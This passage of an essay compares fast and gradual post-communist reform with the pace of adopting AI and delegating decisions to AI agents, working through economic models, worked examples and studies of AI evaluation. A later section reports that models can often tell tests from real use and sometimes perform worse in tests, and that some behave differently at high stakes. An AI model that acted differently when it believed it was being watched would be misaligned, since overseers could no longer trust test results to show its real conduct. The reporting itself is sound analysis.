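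Popov prefers to explain the differences by the strength of the state, which he measures by how far government revenue fell as a share of the economy. With this measure and inflation added, his equation explains 85% of the differences. But a collapsing economy also reduces tax revenue, so some of the causation must run the other way. China also fits badly, because its revenue share fell by more than half. Popov attributes that fall to a deliberate choice by a strong government. He may be right, but his measure can't distinguish a chosen fall in revenue from one caused by a weak state.

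The reform debate suggests that anyone who compares firms that hand decisions to AI early with firms that wait will face the same difficulty, though this is an inference and not a finding about AI. If firms as well placed to delegate as Anthropic do so early and prosper, their good conditions may explain both their speed and their success. A hospital or town council that moved as fast would not gain those conditions by doing so.

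### The prospect of joining the European Union

Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and the Baltic states could all expect to join the European Union (EU) if they reformed. Roland thinks economists, himself included, at first badly underrated how much this prospect mattered. It made people more willing to put up with hardship and gave them far more to lose by returning to the old system. It also gave officials a reason to enforce the law and encouraged Central European governments to compete for foreign investors by planning further ahead than their neighbours. Russia had no such prospect, and many Russians experienced the transition as the loss of an empire.

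The two camps largely agree on the facts here. Lipton recalls that each new government in the region faced the test of whether a policy would "lead us back to Europe", which ruled out much experimentation. If so, part of the apparent benefit of fast reform came from being near Germany. Roland also concludes that, because the EU made reversal so unlikely, Central European reformers may have moved faster than they needed to.

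Sieroń uses the Baltic states to answer the point about starting conditions. They had been part of the Soviet Union, but they reformed radically and did better than the other former Soviet republics. This is good evidence against the view that a Soviet past determined outcomes by itself. But it cannot isolate the effect of speed, because the Baltic states were also the only former Soviet republics with a realistic chance of early EU membership.

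### China and the trouble with labels

Most of the regressions leave China out. Sieroń defends treating China separately because it was mainly agricultural, had no hyperinflation and still had a ruling party that could carry out reforms. Millions of Chinese farmers could move into new rural industries while the old state factories kept running, but in the Soviet Union such factories made up most of the economy.

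These differences are real, but excluding China affects which reformers look better. Fast reformers have the better record among the European and former Soviet countries, yet the most successful reformer of all, China, was a slow one. Vietnam started from much the same position as China, moved much faster on prices and also grew without a recession. Together, the two countries suggest that a poor farming economy with a functioning government could do well at either speed.

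It isn't settled that China was gradual in the ways that mattered. Reform took decades across the country, but a single village could go from collective to family farming very quickly. Bramall (2009), in *Out of the Darkness*, argues that China did best where reform was thorough, as in farming and rural industry, and worse where it was partial. He blames the two-price system for creating a class of people who grew rich by buying at the state price and selling at the market price. He thinks a reform worth doing should be done quickly and completely, but he opposes freeing finance, which many other advocates of speed wanted.

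Poland, conversely, was slower than the term "shock therapy" suggests. Sieroń himself notes that inflation did not fall below 10% until the end of 1998, energy prices rose to market levels in several steps, the budget was back in deficit by 1992, and the state still owns a relatively large share of industry. Poland quickly let managers set prices and choose trading partners, but was slow to transfer the right to appoint those managers. Russia rushed both. Calling both countries fast obscures this difference, which may be the most important one.

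Defenders of speed often reply that Russia never completed its big bang. Havrylyshyn suggests that by the mid-1990s Russia and Ukraine may have needed an even bigger one than Poland's, because powerful groups had captured the reform process. He could be right. Roland objects that it is "nearly a tautology" to explain a failure afterwards by saying that the policies were wrong or incomplete, and that reformers can only do what politics allows. If Russian politics was always going to stop the reforms halfway, a big bang there could only have produced a halfway reform.

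Sieroń similarly suggests that gradualism in Eastern Europe was mostly disguised obstruction of reform. Some of it surely was, but if every failed fast reform is classed as incomplete and every failed slow one as obstruction, no country's experience could count against speed. A fair test has to classify countries by what their governments did at the start, before the results are known.

### What survives these objections

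The best-supported finding is that growth did not return until a country had brought inflation under control. Nearly all of the 23 studies that Havrylyshyn reviewed found this, and Popov's equations give the same result. Neither side in the debate over speed defends ending hyperinflation slowly.

Freeing prices all at once probably did not make Central Europe's recession much worse. Poland freed them all at once and Hungary moved gradually, yet official output fell by about the same amount in both. This is only one pair of countries, and Hungary had already been loosening controls for two decades, but the comparison is evidence against the idea that sudden change must do far more damage than slow change. The same step went very badly in Russia, where the government could neither control inflation nor keep its own services running.

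The evidence for rapid privatisation is much weaker. Zinnes, Eilat and Sachs, whose work Havrylyshyn reviews, found that a change of owner had almost no effect by itself. It helped only where real competition and the pressure on firms to cover their own losses had passed a minimum level. Poland privatised slowly without obvious harm, while Russia's quick sales created the obstructive new owners that Roland describes.

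In the regressions, countries that ended up with more market reform tended to grow faster in the long run, after an initial loss. This doesn't show how quickly they should have reformed, though people usually draw broader conclusions from it. A slow reformer that gets to the same place in the end gives up only the gains of the years in between, and it may avoid some mistakes. But if it stops halfway or turns back, it can lose nearly everything it set out to gain. How much a country stands to lose by going slowly therefore depends heavily on how likely it is to finish.

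## When does the risk of turning back favour going slowly?

A government may undo a reform because it has failed, or opponents may win power and undo one that was working. The best-known formal argument for gradualism is about the first kind of reversal, and the most serious objection to that argument is about the second.

### A first step that costs less to undo

Dewatripont and Roland (1995), in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, imagine a government with two possible reforms, such as freeing prices and privatising state firms. It can do both at once (a "big bang"), or do one now and decide about the other later. Each reform works better alongside the other, but the government can't know in advance whether the complete package will leave the economy as a whole much better or much worse off.

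Carrying out one reform gives the government some evidence about how the package will turn out, and undoing one reform costs less than undoing two. In the model, an economy with only one of the reforms does so badly that going back is better than stopping there, despite the cost.

Write *BB* for the expected value of the big bang and *GR* for that of the gradual path. Roland splits the difference between them into three terms, which in slightly simplified notation are

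*GR* − *BB* = −(1 − *δ*)*S* − (1 − *δ*)*BB* + *δm*(*L* − *c*).

Here *δ*, between 0 and 1, is the weight the government puts on the future, and *S* is the economy's loss while it is half reformed. The middle term is the cost of waiting for the full benefits. In the last term, *m* is the chance that the first reform brings news bad enough to turn back, *L* is the expected loss from continuing despite that news, and *c* is the cost of undoing one reform.

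If the package is worth trying at all, only the last term can favour going slowly, and only when the outcome is uncertain and undoing the complete package would cause large losses. If the government already knows that the package will succeed, the term is zero, because no bad news can arrive. If even the complete package can be undone without loss, the government can try everything at once and cancel it if it fails.

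For going slowly to be better, the government must also be uncertain about the overall gain from reform. Suppose it knows that reform will benefit 60% of people and hurt 40%, but not who will be in each group. A first step may show who wins, but it cannot change the estimate of the overall gain. In a version of the model where the only uncertainty is about who wins and who loses, the big bang always does at least as well as the gradual path.

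### A worked example

Some invented numbers make the trade-off easier to see. Let success be worth 100. Undoing everything costs 60, undoing only the first step costs 15, and taking the slower path costs 10 whatever happens. Let *p* be the chance that the package is a failure, and *q* the chance that the first step reveals this if it is. The expected values are then

big bang: 100(1 − *p*) − 60*p*

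gradual: 100(1 − *p*) − 10 − *p*[15*q* + 60(1 − *q*)].

The difference between the two, 45*pq* − 10, is the expected advantage of going slowly. Catching a failure early saves 45, and the government gives up 10 for the chance to do so. Going slowly is better when *pq* is greater than 10/45. If the first step always reveals failure, going slowly is better once the chance of failure exceeds about 22%. If it reveals failure only half the time, the threshold doubles to about 44%.

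The government can also leave the old system alone, which is worth zero in this example. That puts an upper limit on both kinds of reform.

| Failures that the first step reveals | Big bang is best when the chance of failure is | Gradualism is best when it is | No reform is best when it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | below 22% | 22–78% | above 78% |
| Half | below 44% | 44–65% | above 65% |
| A quarter | below 63% | never | above 63% |

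With a 70% chance of failure, a big bang has an expected loss of 12, but a gradual reform whose first step reveals every failure has an expected gain of 9.5. This fits Dewatripont and Roland's finding that gradual packages may be easier to start. The bottom row is less encouraging for gradual reform because, with these numbers, the slow path is never the best choice if the first step reveals fewer than about 36% of failures, however risky the reform is.

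The example favours gradualism in one respect by assuming that a good package never looks bad at the start. Complementarity makes such false alarms quite likely, since the first reform has to work without its partner. A government that abandons a good package loses the 100 and another 15 in going back. With a 30% chance of failure and a first step that reveals every failure, the slow path is ahead by 3.5. If the government also drops one good package in ten because it looks like a failure, the slow path loses 8 and falls behind.

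In practice nobody knows *p* either. Erbas (2002), in *Primer on Reforms in a Second-Best Ambiguous Environment*, treats this as a further reason to put off some reforms, because better information about the odds may arrive in the meantime. Much as in the example, he adds the condition that the costs of waiting must not outweigh the costs of reversal.

The same reasoning applies to AI, though this is an inference from the model. A firm that wants an agent to buy its supplies can set a small spending limit as the first step. Whether this is better than granting the full mandate at once depends on *q*, here how well behaviour at low stakes predicts behaviour at high stakes. A trial that predicts little delays the benefits and catches few of the failures. A firm that could withdraw the full mandate without loss would also gain little from a trial, but the loss can be large if staff have left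 or supplier contracts have been broken.

### Reversals in 25 countries

Merlevede and Schoors (2005), in *On the speed of economic reform*, tried to measure the harm done by turning back. They used data from 25 post-communist countries and a reform index that runs from 1 (a planned economy) to 4.3 (a market economy). They counted any fall in the index as a reversal, and 12 of the 25 countries had at least one.

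Earlier growth regressions handled reversals badly. If new reform lowers growth in its first year, a linear equation implies that undoing reform raises growth in its first year, which makes reversal look painless. Merlevede and Schoors gave reversals a separate term that grows with the amount of reform a country already has. They also estimated equations for growth, reform and foreign investment together, because each can affect the others. For example, growth makes further reform easier, and past reform attracts foreign investors.

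The estimates suggest that raising the index by one point lowered growth by about 12 percentage points that year and added about 3.3 points in each later year. They also imply that a one-point fall in the index lowers growth by about 4 percentage points for a country at level 2 and about 20 for a country at level 4. These figures are rough, and the estimated first-year drop in growth from new reform is too imprecise to distinguish statistically from zero.

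Merlevede and Schoors then simulated an average country on two paths: a big bang that reaches the top of the index in the fourth year, and a gradual path that takes nine years. After two years, output is down by about 32% under the big bang and 23% under gradualism. Without a reversal, the fast reformer overtakes the gradual one in the fifth year and stays ahead. If both fall back to level 2 in the third year, the fast reformer loses so much that it does not catch up within the nine years.

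The choice therefore depends on how likely a reversal is. The table gives the probability above which gradualism does better.

| What the government cares about | Reversal in year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at the end of the transition | 52% | 41% | 43% |
| Total output over the whole transition | 29% | 26% | 31% |
| Total output, with later years discounted | 24% | 22% | 28% |

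The thresholds are lower for total output because that measure includes the deep early slump of the big bang.

The figure of 12 countries out of 25, or 48%, includes small slips at any time, while the simulated reversal behind these thresholds is a collapse to level 2 in one particular early year, which must be much rarer. Comparing the 48% with the thresholds therefore doesn't show that most governments should have gone slowly, though Merlevede and Schoors come close to concluding this. They also assume that fast and slow reformers face the same risk of reversal and fall back to the same level, so the fast reformer always falls further.

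The simulation also leaves out learning. The slow reformer in Dewatripont and Roland's model gains by discovering a mistake early, whereas in the simulation it gains only because it has built less when the reversal comes. The results support the claim that turning back costs more the further a country has gone, but they don't test whether the first steps of a reform reveal that it is failing.

### Slowness as a cause of reversal

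A slow reform gives its opponents more time. In *Putty-clay politics in transition economies*, Lyons, Rausser and Simon (1996) object that gradualist models assume a single government firmly in control, able to see the result of each step before choosing the next. During a transition, they argue, political power is still contested, and interest groups compete to shape the new rules before they become fixed. The old communist elite is weakest just after the collapse. As the transition drags on, the public may lose patience with the reformers and become less critical of the old elite, which can then use its recovered influence to collect rents. Lyons and colleagues do not conclude that speed is always right, because a very disruptive transition also makes the economy less productive.

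Merlevede and Schoors' own simulation gives this objection some support. Growth returns in the fourth year under the big bang and a year or two later under gradualism. If voters judge a reformer by whether the economy is growing, a fast reformer can win an election in the fourth year and a gradual one loses it. If they instead compare output with what the other path would have delivered, a gradual reformer wins any election before the fifth year, even with no risk of reversal. But voters never see the other path, so the growth test is probably closer to how they decide.

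In the worked example, a small added risk of reversal can change the answer. With a 30% chance of failure and a first step that reveals every failure, gradualism is ahead by only 3.5. That lead disappears if going slowly adds a little over 4 percentage points to the chance that opponents overturn a good reform after its first step. With a 50% chance of failure, the extra risk would have to be about 22 points. The political objection to gradualism is therefore much stronger when the reform is probably sound than when it is as likely to fail as to succeed.

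According to *The Role of Political Constraints in Transition Strategies*, advocates of fast and slow reform both ultimately want reforms that nobody can reverse. The cost of 60 to undo everything is a pure loss if the package is bad, but it protects the package if it is good.

Gradualism can also make reversal less likely by encouraging investment, as Dewatripont and Roland (1993) found in an earlier version of their paper. A business that doubts whether a sweeping package will survive has reason to wait before building a factory. After a first step has gone well, it has less reason to wait, and the factories that get built make reversal more expensive. Gradualism has this advantage only if the first step goes well.

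### How much a trial reveals

China has run perhaps more policy trials than any other country, and its record shows how a first step can mislead. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2025) studies its experiments since 1980 and finds that local politicians put extra effort into trials. Nobody could repeat that effort when the policy went national, and the central government did not fully allow for this when it judged the results. The working-paper version reports that more than 80% of the experiments took place in areas that were economically better off than average. A trial like this makes a bad policy look good, which corresponds to a low *q* in the worked example. A firm that tests an AI agent in its keenest department, with the vendor's engineers on hand, is likely to be misled in the same way.

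A further problem with AI trials is that the system itself may behave differently when more is at stake. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure sum and an even gamble, and raised the gamble's average value in steps from $10 to $10 million. All four leading models they tested became more cautious as the sums grew. Claude Sonnet 5 would give up about 10% of the average value to avoid a $10 gamble and about 24% to avoid a $10 million one, which means accepting a sure sum of about $7.6 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral towards risk at $10 but would give up about 8% at $10 million. Two smaller open models hardly changed.

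An owner may want an agent to be more cautious with larger sums, and people behave in a similar way. But an owner who chose an agent for its appetite for risk at $1,000 would find it more cautious at $10 million. Repeating the small trial would not reveal the difference, because GPT-5.6 Sol's choices barely changed in a separate small-stakes test when the researchers reworded the question or reversed the options. All these choices were hypothetical, and Mikaelson and colleagues do not claim that they predict what an agent does when it can act.

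It is hard to guess in advance whether a model will behave better or worse when the stakes are higher. *ContextAdapt* (2026) scored how appropriately 12 models behaved in professional scenarios. On average they scored 83% when the stakes were low and 94% when they were high. But in 43 of the 144 combinations of model, profession and value, the score changed by more than 20 points between low and high stakes, and in 5 of those it was worse at high stakes. In one comparison, the score of Google's Gemma 3 27B fell from 92.5% at low stakes to 30% at high stakes.

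A trial can also miss a failure simply because it is rare. Suppose an agent makes one disastrous purchase in every 10,000. A trial of 1,000 purchases has about a 10% chance of including one, so *q* for this kind of failure is about 10%, far below the 36% at which going slowly becomes worthwhile in the example. Catching the fault half the time would take about 7,000 purchases. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) offers a partial remedy. It measures how close each test question comes to causing a failure, even when none occurs, and extrapolates from the worst few of 1,000 questions to what 100,000 might produce. The forecasts were accurate for several kinds of bad behaviour but were sensitive to the choice of test questions.

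The best recent evidence that tests can predict behaviour in use comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. They then compared the rate of misbehaviour in these replies with the rate after release. Where the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, against 54% for prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. Its forecasts of the rates themselves were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change, and the worst was too low by a factor of 21.

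This helps a firm that wants to replace one model with another in the same job, but it is less useful for raising an agent's spending limit a hundredfold, because past conversations contain no examples of the larger job. Williams and colleagues warn against relying on the method when a model gains substantially new powers to act, and note that a sample of a million conversations will probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in ten million.

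A firm could instead simulate the high-stakes job, but models can often tell a test from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of those from standard tests, but only about 5% of those from real conversations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models sometimes perform worse in tests than elsewhere, so a test score may not show what a model will do with real money. This problem particularly affects high-stakes tests. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that many of the risks it looks for arise only in tasks that nobody has yet given to AI, so a model has good reason to suspect a test. A small trial with real money avoids that suspicion, but it doesn't show how the model behaves when the stakes are high.

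A good trial result can go out of date. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) tracked an agent in commercial use and found that its performance changed even when the release records showed no new version. A government that frees prices in one province can assume that prices will work in much the same way next year, but a firm that widens a mandate based on a six-month-old trial may be giving it to an agent that now behaves differently.

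Developers may be able to raise *q* directly by building agents whose failures are easier to foresee. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) did this by repeatedly splitting the training examples into a small set that stood in for the test and a large one that stood in for deployment, and training the model so that its worst results on the small set predicted its worst results on the large one. Forecasts became much more accurate, with little or no loss of performance. However, one experiment was a game in which the model had to keep a password secret, a task very different from running a purchasing department. As with small-stakes trials, forecasts can also still fail when deployment brings a rare kind of input that the test did not contain.

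## How fast should adoption go when harm is uncertain or people adjust slowly?

Even a change that nobody wants to reverse can come too fast. A new technology may be dangerous in ways that take years to discover, or the people it displaces may need years to find other work. Economists have modelled both problems for AI and automation, so their results apply more directly than the record of post-communist reform, though many of the numbers they put into the models are guesses.

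### Waiting for news of a disaster

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, meaning it turns out to have very harmful uses. If one happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and they go on doing damage. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so society grows more confident by waiting.

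A sector should switch once the extra output is worth more than the expected loss from getting stuck. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, and a disaster would do at least as much damage as the technology produces, the condition is

*N* − *O* > *μλη* [*O*/(*ρ* − *g*₀) + (*d* − 1)*N*/(*ρ* − *g*₁)].

*O* and *N* are the sector's yearly output with the old and the new technology, which grow at rates *g*₀ and *g*₁. *μ* is the probability that a disaster is coming, and *λ* is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is. *η* is the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and *ρ* is the rate at which society discounts the future. Damage after a disaster is *d* times the new technology's output. For a sector that cannot switch back, the bracket therefore adds up two permanent losses, the old technology's output and the damage beyond what the new technology still produces.

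In a numerical example in the 2023 working version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should take about 40 years to reach every sector. They assume a 20% initial chance of disaster, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors that have switched to the new technology cannot go back, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old and new technologies start out equally productive, but the new one's productivity grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster. Solving the condition for adoption with these numbers shows that no sector should switch for the first 18 years, and that the most dangerous one should wait until about year 43.

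Faster growth in a technology can justify slower adoption. If the new technology grows 1.8 points faster, the first sector should switch in about year 9, but the last should wait until about year 59. This is partly because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Its benefits also grow almost as fast as society discounts them, so delaying them by a few years loses little of their value. In sectors where the damage from a disaster would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

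The long wait in the example depends heavily on the assumption that the new technology starts with no advantage. If it raised output by a little over 25% from the first day, the least dangerous sectors should switch at once, even with a 20% chance of disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge enormous uncertainty about the numbers. Their condition is more useful for identifying what to find out than for setting a date for adoption.

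### Why firms move too fast, and what would slow them

A private firm makes the same comparison but counts only the damage it bears itself, so it switches earlier. In one illustration, a firm in the most dangerous sector counts damage of about 2.2 times its output when the true figure is 5 times. With the slower-growing technology, it would switch in about year 31, about 12 years too soon.

Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman cite AI that spreads disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. The sectors that do the most harm to others should adopt last, but they will adopt first if they bear the least of that harm themselves.

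A tax on using the new technology can correct both mistakes if the government sets a separate rate for each sector. The right yearly tax equals the expected damage that the firm ignores,

*μλη*(*d* − *p*)*N*/(*ρ* − *g*₁),

where *p* is the damage that the firm does count, again as a multiple of output. For the most dangerous sector in the example, this comes to about 25% of output in year 31, when the firm first wants to switch, and about 14% by year 43. The tax disappears in the long run only if *λ* is larger than *g*₁, so that society's fears fade faster than the potential damage grows. A one-off tax on adoption can do the same job.

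Governments will rarely know enough to set a separate tax rate for each sector. A single rate delays adoption everywhere but doesn't change the order, because the firms with the least to lose still adopt first. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider banning the new technology in the most dangerous sectors until a fixed date, while letting the rest choose freely. They prove that some ban of this kind always improves on leaving firms alone, as long as firms bear less than the full damage. Combining the ban with a single tax rate works better than either alone.

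Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that a tax on expected harm also falls short if developers disagree about the danger and the regulator cannot observe their beliefs. They propose that the regulator either release an algorithm at once or test it on a limited scale first, then use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it.

### The case for learning by use

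Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about harms as time passes, no matter how few sectors use the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, replies that some harms appear only when the technology is used. If so, society learns nothing about them by waiting, and faster adoption can be the safer way to discover them.

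The model in Gans's 2024 draft has two periods. The chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI, so full adoption is certain to reveal any harm. Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 3 per period. Suppose also that society cares equally about both periods. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 33%. The table shows the best level of adoption in the first period when society learns from use.

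| Chance that AI is harmful | Best first step if society can stop later | Best first step if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | Adopt everywhere | Adopt everywhere |
| 25% | Adopt everywhere | Adopt in three-quarters of the economy |
| 33% | Adopt everywhere | Adopt in half |
| 45% | Adopt everywhere | Do not adopt |
| 60% | Do not adopt | Do not adopt |

If society can stop using AI, it should adopt it everywhere even when the chance of harm is 45%, because finding out whether AI is harmful is worth risking one bad period. If society cannot stop, there is again a case for caution. Gans's argument for speed therefore depends on being able to withdraw AI as well as on how people learn.

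Gans's argument also assumes that learning about harms requires AI to be used across a large share of the economy, which is doubtful for some harms. A company that places a million orders a year would very probably discover even a one-in-10,000 fault in a purchasing agent by giving it 3% of the orders. The assumption is more plausible for harms that arise when many agents deal with one another, such as the tacit price-fixing that appeared among simulated AI traders, because these harms may stay hidden until agents are common.

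In practice, people learn about a technology both by scaling it up and by waiting, as does the firm that Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study in *Technology Speed Limits*. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it gains more from success than society does or suffers less from failure. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the best policy is an adaptive speed limit, in which the regulator caps how far the firm may have scaled up by each date and adjusts the cap as news comes in. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself. Because the firm is keener to scale up than society is, it stays below the cap only when it has a good reason to wait, and society then benefits from the wait too.

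This policy gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm knows and however keen it is. Of the policies with that guarantee, it is the only one the regulator will never have reason to abandon halfway. But the proof doesn't establish how fast the limit should rise, because that depends on how much people learn from use and how much from waiting.

Time can also make a technology safer if someone uses it to reduce the risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a leading AI laboratory that must keep the monthly risk of catastrophe under a limit without falling more than a year behind its normal schedule. In Gan's scenario, safety research has to cut the danger from the final model by a factor of about 57. That takes at least 17 months with all the laboratory's computing power, and the laboratory has 30 months in total. If safety research is less than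 57% as productive as assumed, the laboratory cannot meet both the risk limit and the deadline, however it divides its time.

Gan's main alternative is to do safety research first and develop the stronger models afterwards. If safety research is only just productive enough for this plan to work, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services. These figures come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

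### A temporary tax while workers move

Even if the technology is harmless and everyone gains in the end, the transition can be too fast for the people whose jobs it replaces, as Lehr and Restrepo (2024) show in *Optimal Gradualism*. In their model, the economy is a set of islands, each representing a kind of job. A new technology can do the work of some islands, and it gets cheaper over time. As it does, wages on those islands fall, and workers leave only when a chance to move comes up. After *t* years, the share of the original workers still there is *e*^(−*at*), where *a* is the yearly rate of moving.

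The government could slow the fall in wages by taxing the technology. For a given rate of moving, the best tax at each moment is the sum, over all groups of workers, of

(*W*/*M*) × (*v* − 1) × *ε*.

*W* is the group's total wages, and *M* is total spending on the technology. An extra dollar is worth *v* times as much to this group as to the average person, and *ε* is the percentage by which the group's wage falls when use of the technology rises by 1%. Suppose total wages in the disrupted jobs are twice the spending on the technology, an extra dollar is worth 20% more to those workers than to the average person, and a 1% rise in use cuts their wage by 0.2%. This group then adds 2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points, to the tax. As workers leave, *W* shrinks and *v* moves towards 1, so the tax fades to zero.

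Lehr and Restrepo estimate how quickly workers leave disrupted jobs from how badly those workers fared. Americans in routine jobs in 1985 had 16% slower wage growth over the next 22 years than similar workers in other jobs, which suggests that few of them moved to other work. They estimate that 2.7% of workers leave routine jobs each year and 1.8% leave jobs exposed to Chinese imports. At those rates, 76% of the workers in routine jobs and 84% of those in import-exposed jobs would still be there after ten years, not counting retirement.

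For routine jobs, these estimates justify a tax on automation of 7.5–10% between 1985 and 1995, falling to about 1% by 2020 in the fastest scenario. Without the tax, automation left displaced workers 1–3% worse off over their lifetimes. With it, they are up to 1% better off, while other workers' gain shrinks from about 8% to about 6–7%.

None of this is a reason to slow improvement in the technology itself. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that if automation had advanced at half the speed, Americans would have been about 0.4% worse off, even with no tax in place. Suppose a machine does $100 of work for $90. A 5% tax raises its cost to $94.50, which gives workers some protection, and the government can return the $4.50 to households. If the machine costs $94.50 because engineers have made less progress, workers get the same protection but the $4.50 is lost. Once the best taxes are in place, faster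 progress always helps, because a government can use taxes to reproduce the effects of slower progress and keep the revenue.

The same method applies to economic reform. Colombia cut its effective tariffs, which include surcharges and other barriers, by an average of 45 percentage points between 1990 and 1992. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that workers left the protected industries at about 3% a year. At that rate, the best path would have left tariffs at a quarter of their original level after ten years. Colombia's faster cuts would have been justified only if workers had left at about 20% a year.

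The recommended path begins with a large immediate tariff cut, so it is less gradual than it sounds. The calculation behind it also leaves out the Colombian government's reason for moving fast. The government had planned to cut tariffs in stages but feared that political opposition would stop the cuts partway.

The case for a tax is weaker if it discourages people from moving. The tax should then fade sooner, and the government may even need to subsidise the technology later. The government would not need the tax at all if it could identify the displaced workers and pay them directly, but Lehr and Restrepo doubt that it can do this cheaply.

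### Borrowing limits and retraining queues

The automation tax in Lehr and Restrepo's model gives up some output to help people who have lost out. Beraja and Zorzi (2024) argue in *Inefficient Automation* that slowing automation can be right even for a government that does not care about inequality. Displaced workers expect to earn more once they find new work, so they want to borrow in the meantime, but lenders turn them away. Firms ignore this when they decide how much to invest in automation. Their investment lowers these workers' incomes early in the transition, when the workers most need the money, in return for later gains.

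In Beraja and Zorzi's model of the American economy, the best policy lengthens the half-life of the transition from 16 years to 22. The tax starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and disappears by about year 25. Displaced workers gain 0.80%, while other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%, for an overall gain of 0.20%. Their 2022 draft had estimated the gain at about 4%. The published version makes the same argument, but the gain is now small enough that a badly designed tax could easily cancel it.

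Lehr and Restrepo mention a shortage of places to retrain as a further reason for going slowly, but neither model includes one. Levy Yeyati (2026) models this shortage in *Too fast to adjust*. In that model, the same number of people eventually lose their jobs at any speed, but a faster transition sends more of them into retraining at once. The queue grows, each person takes longer to get through it, and some give up and leave the labour force.

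Levy Yeyati compares a transition in which adoption takes 14.6 years to rise from 10% to 90% of its final level with one that takes 4.4 years. In the main scenario, the faster transition raises the share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good from 8% to 26%. Gradualists expect this kind of more-than-proportional damage from sudden change, but the growth regressions rule it out by assumption. Even in the slower transition, each extra person displaced at the peak costs the others in the queue the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings, a loss the employer has no reason to consider.

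The faster transition is still worthwhile if AI can raise the level of labour productivity by at least another 7.2%, or 12% if time outside work has no value. Levy Yeyati compares these thresholds with two scenarios based on OECD research, with gains of about 4% and 9%. Only the 9% gain passes the 7.2% threshold, and neither gain reaches 12%.

The results depend heavily on how much work AI replaces. The 7.2% threshold assumes AI eventually automates 35% of labour tasks. The threshold falls to 3.8% if the share is 25% and rises to 9.9% if it is 45%. The capacity of the retraining system is also assumed rather than measured.

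### Managers who lose their authority

All three models of displacement are about people who lose income. A purchasing manager who hands her decisions to an AI agent may keep her job and her salary. In that case, *v* stays at 1 in Lehr and Restrepo's formula and she doesn't need to borrow, so neither their argument nor Beraja and Zorzi's is a reason to slow adoption for her sake.

If she does lose her job, the models apply, but a tax is probably the wrong remedy. A government struggles to tell which workers a technology has displaced, while her employer knows whose decisions it has handed to AI. The employer can pay her directly, which by Lehr and Restrepo's reasoning is better than slowing the technology's adoption.

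Levy Yeyati's queue applies better here, although this too is an inference. Managers who used to make decisions have to learn to set mandates and check what agents do within them, and few people can teach this yet. If a company can train supervisors for five departments a year but hands over twenty at once, some of its agents will work under untrained supervisors for more than three years. In Levy Yeyati's model, workers lose earnings because of the queue, but here much of the harm would fall on suppliers and customers bound by the unchecked decisions. A department head who wants an agent immediately has little reason to consider how much longer other departments will wait for training, so the company as a whole needs to set the pace.

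The models of displacement also use a worker's earnings to measure what society loses. But a manager's knowledge of her suppliers may be worth far more than her salary to a company that has to take decisions back from AI. In Acemoglu and Lensman's condition, *η*, the chance of getting stuck, is fixed, but a company's *η* rises each time an experienced manager leaves. If departures raise it from 25% to 50%, the expected loss from a disaster doubles, and so does the extra output needed to justify the handover.

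## In what order should decisions be handed over?

A company that can train supervisors for only five departments a year has to choose which five hand over decisions first. Reforming governments faced a similar choice, and economists gave them conflicting advice. Some said to start with reforms that would win support for the rest, and others with reforms that would keep inflation and debt under control. Others warned that certain reforms do harm unless they are made together.

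### Popular reforms first

Dewatripont and Roland also used their model of reform speed to study order, and concluded that the best order builds support for later reforms. Roland therefore recommends starting with the reforms most likely to bring voters good news.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the order can matter. Suppose a voter faces two reforms. Reform A is equally likely to bring her a gain of 5 or a loss of 1, and reform B will bring her a certain loss of 3. Neither reform can last without the other, and turning back after the first would leave her 1 worse off than if neither had been tried.

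If the government offers both at once, she expects to gain 2 from A and lose 3 from B, so she votes against. Starting with B doesn't help, because she bears the loss from B before learning anything about A. If the government starts with A, she learns how A turned out before she has to accept B. When A succeeds, finishing the package leaves her 2 better off and turning back leaves her 1 worse off, so she votes for B. When A fails, she votes to turn back. On average she gains 0.5 from starting with A, so she supports it even though she would reject both reforms offered together.

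The result depends on complementarity. If reform A could last on its own, she would keep her gain of 5 and vote against B.

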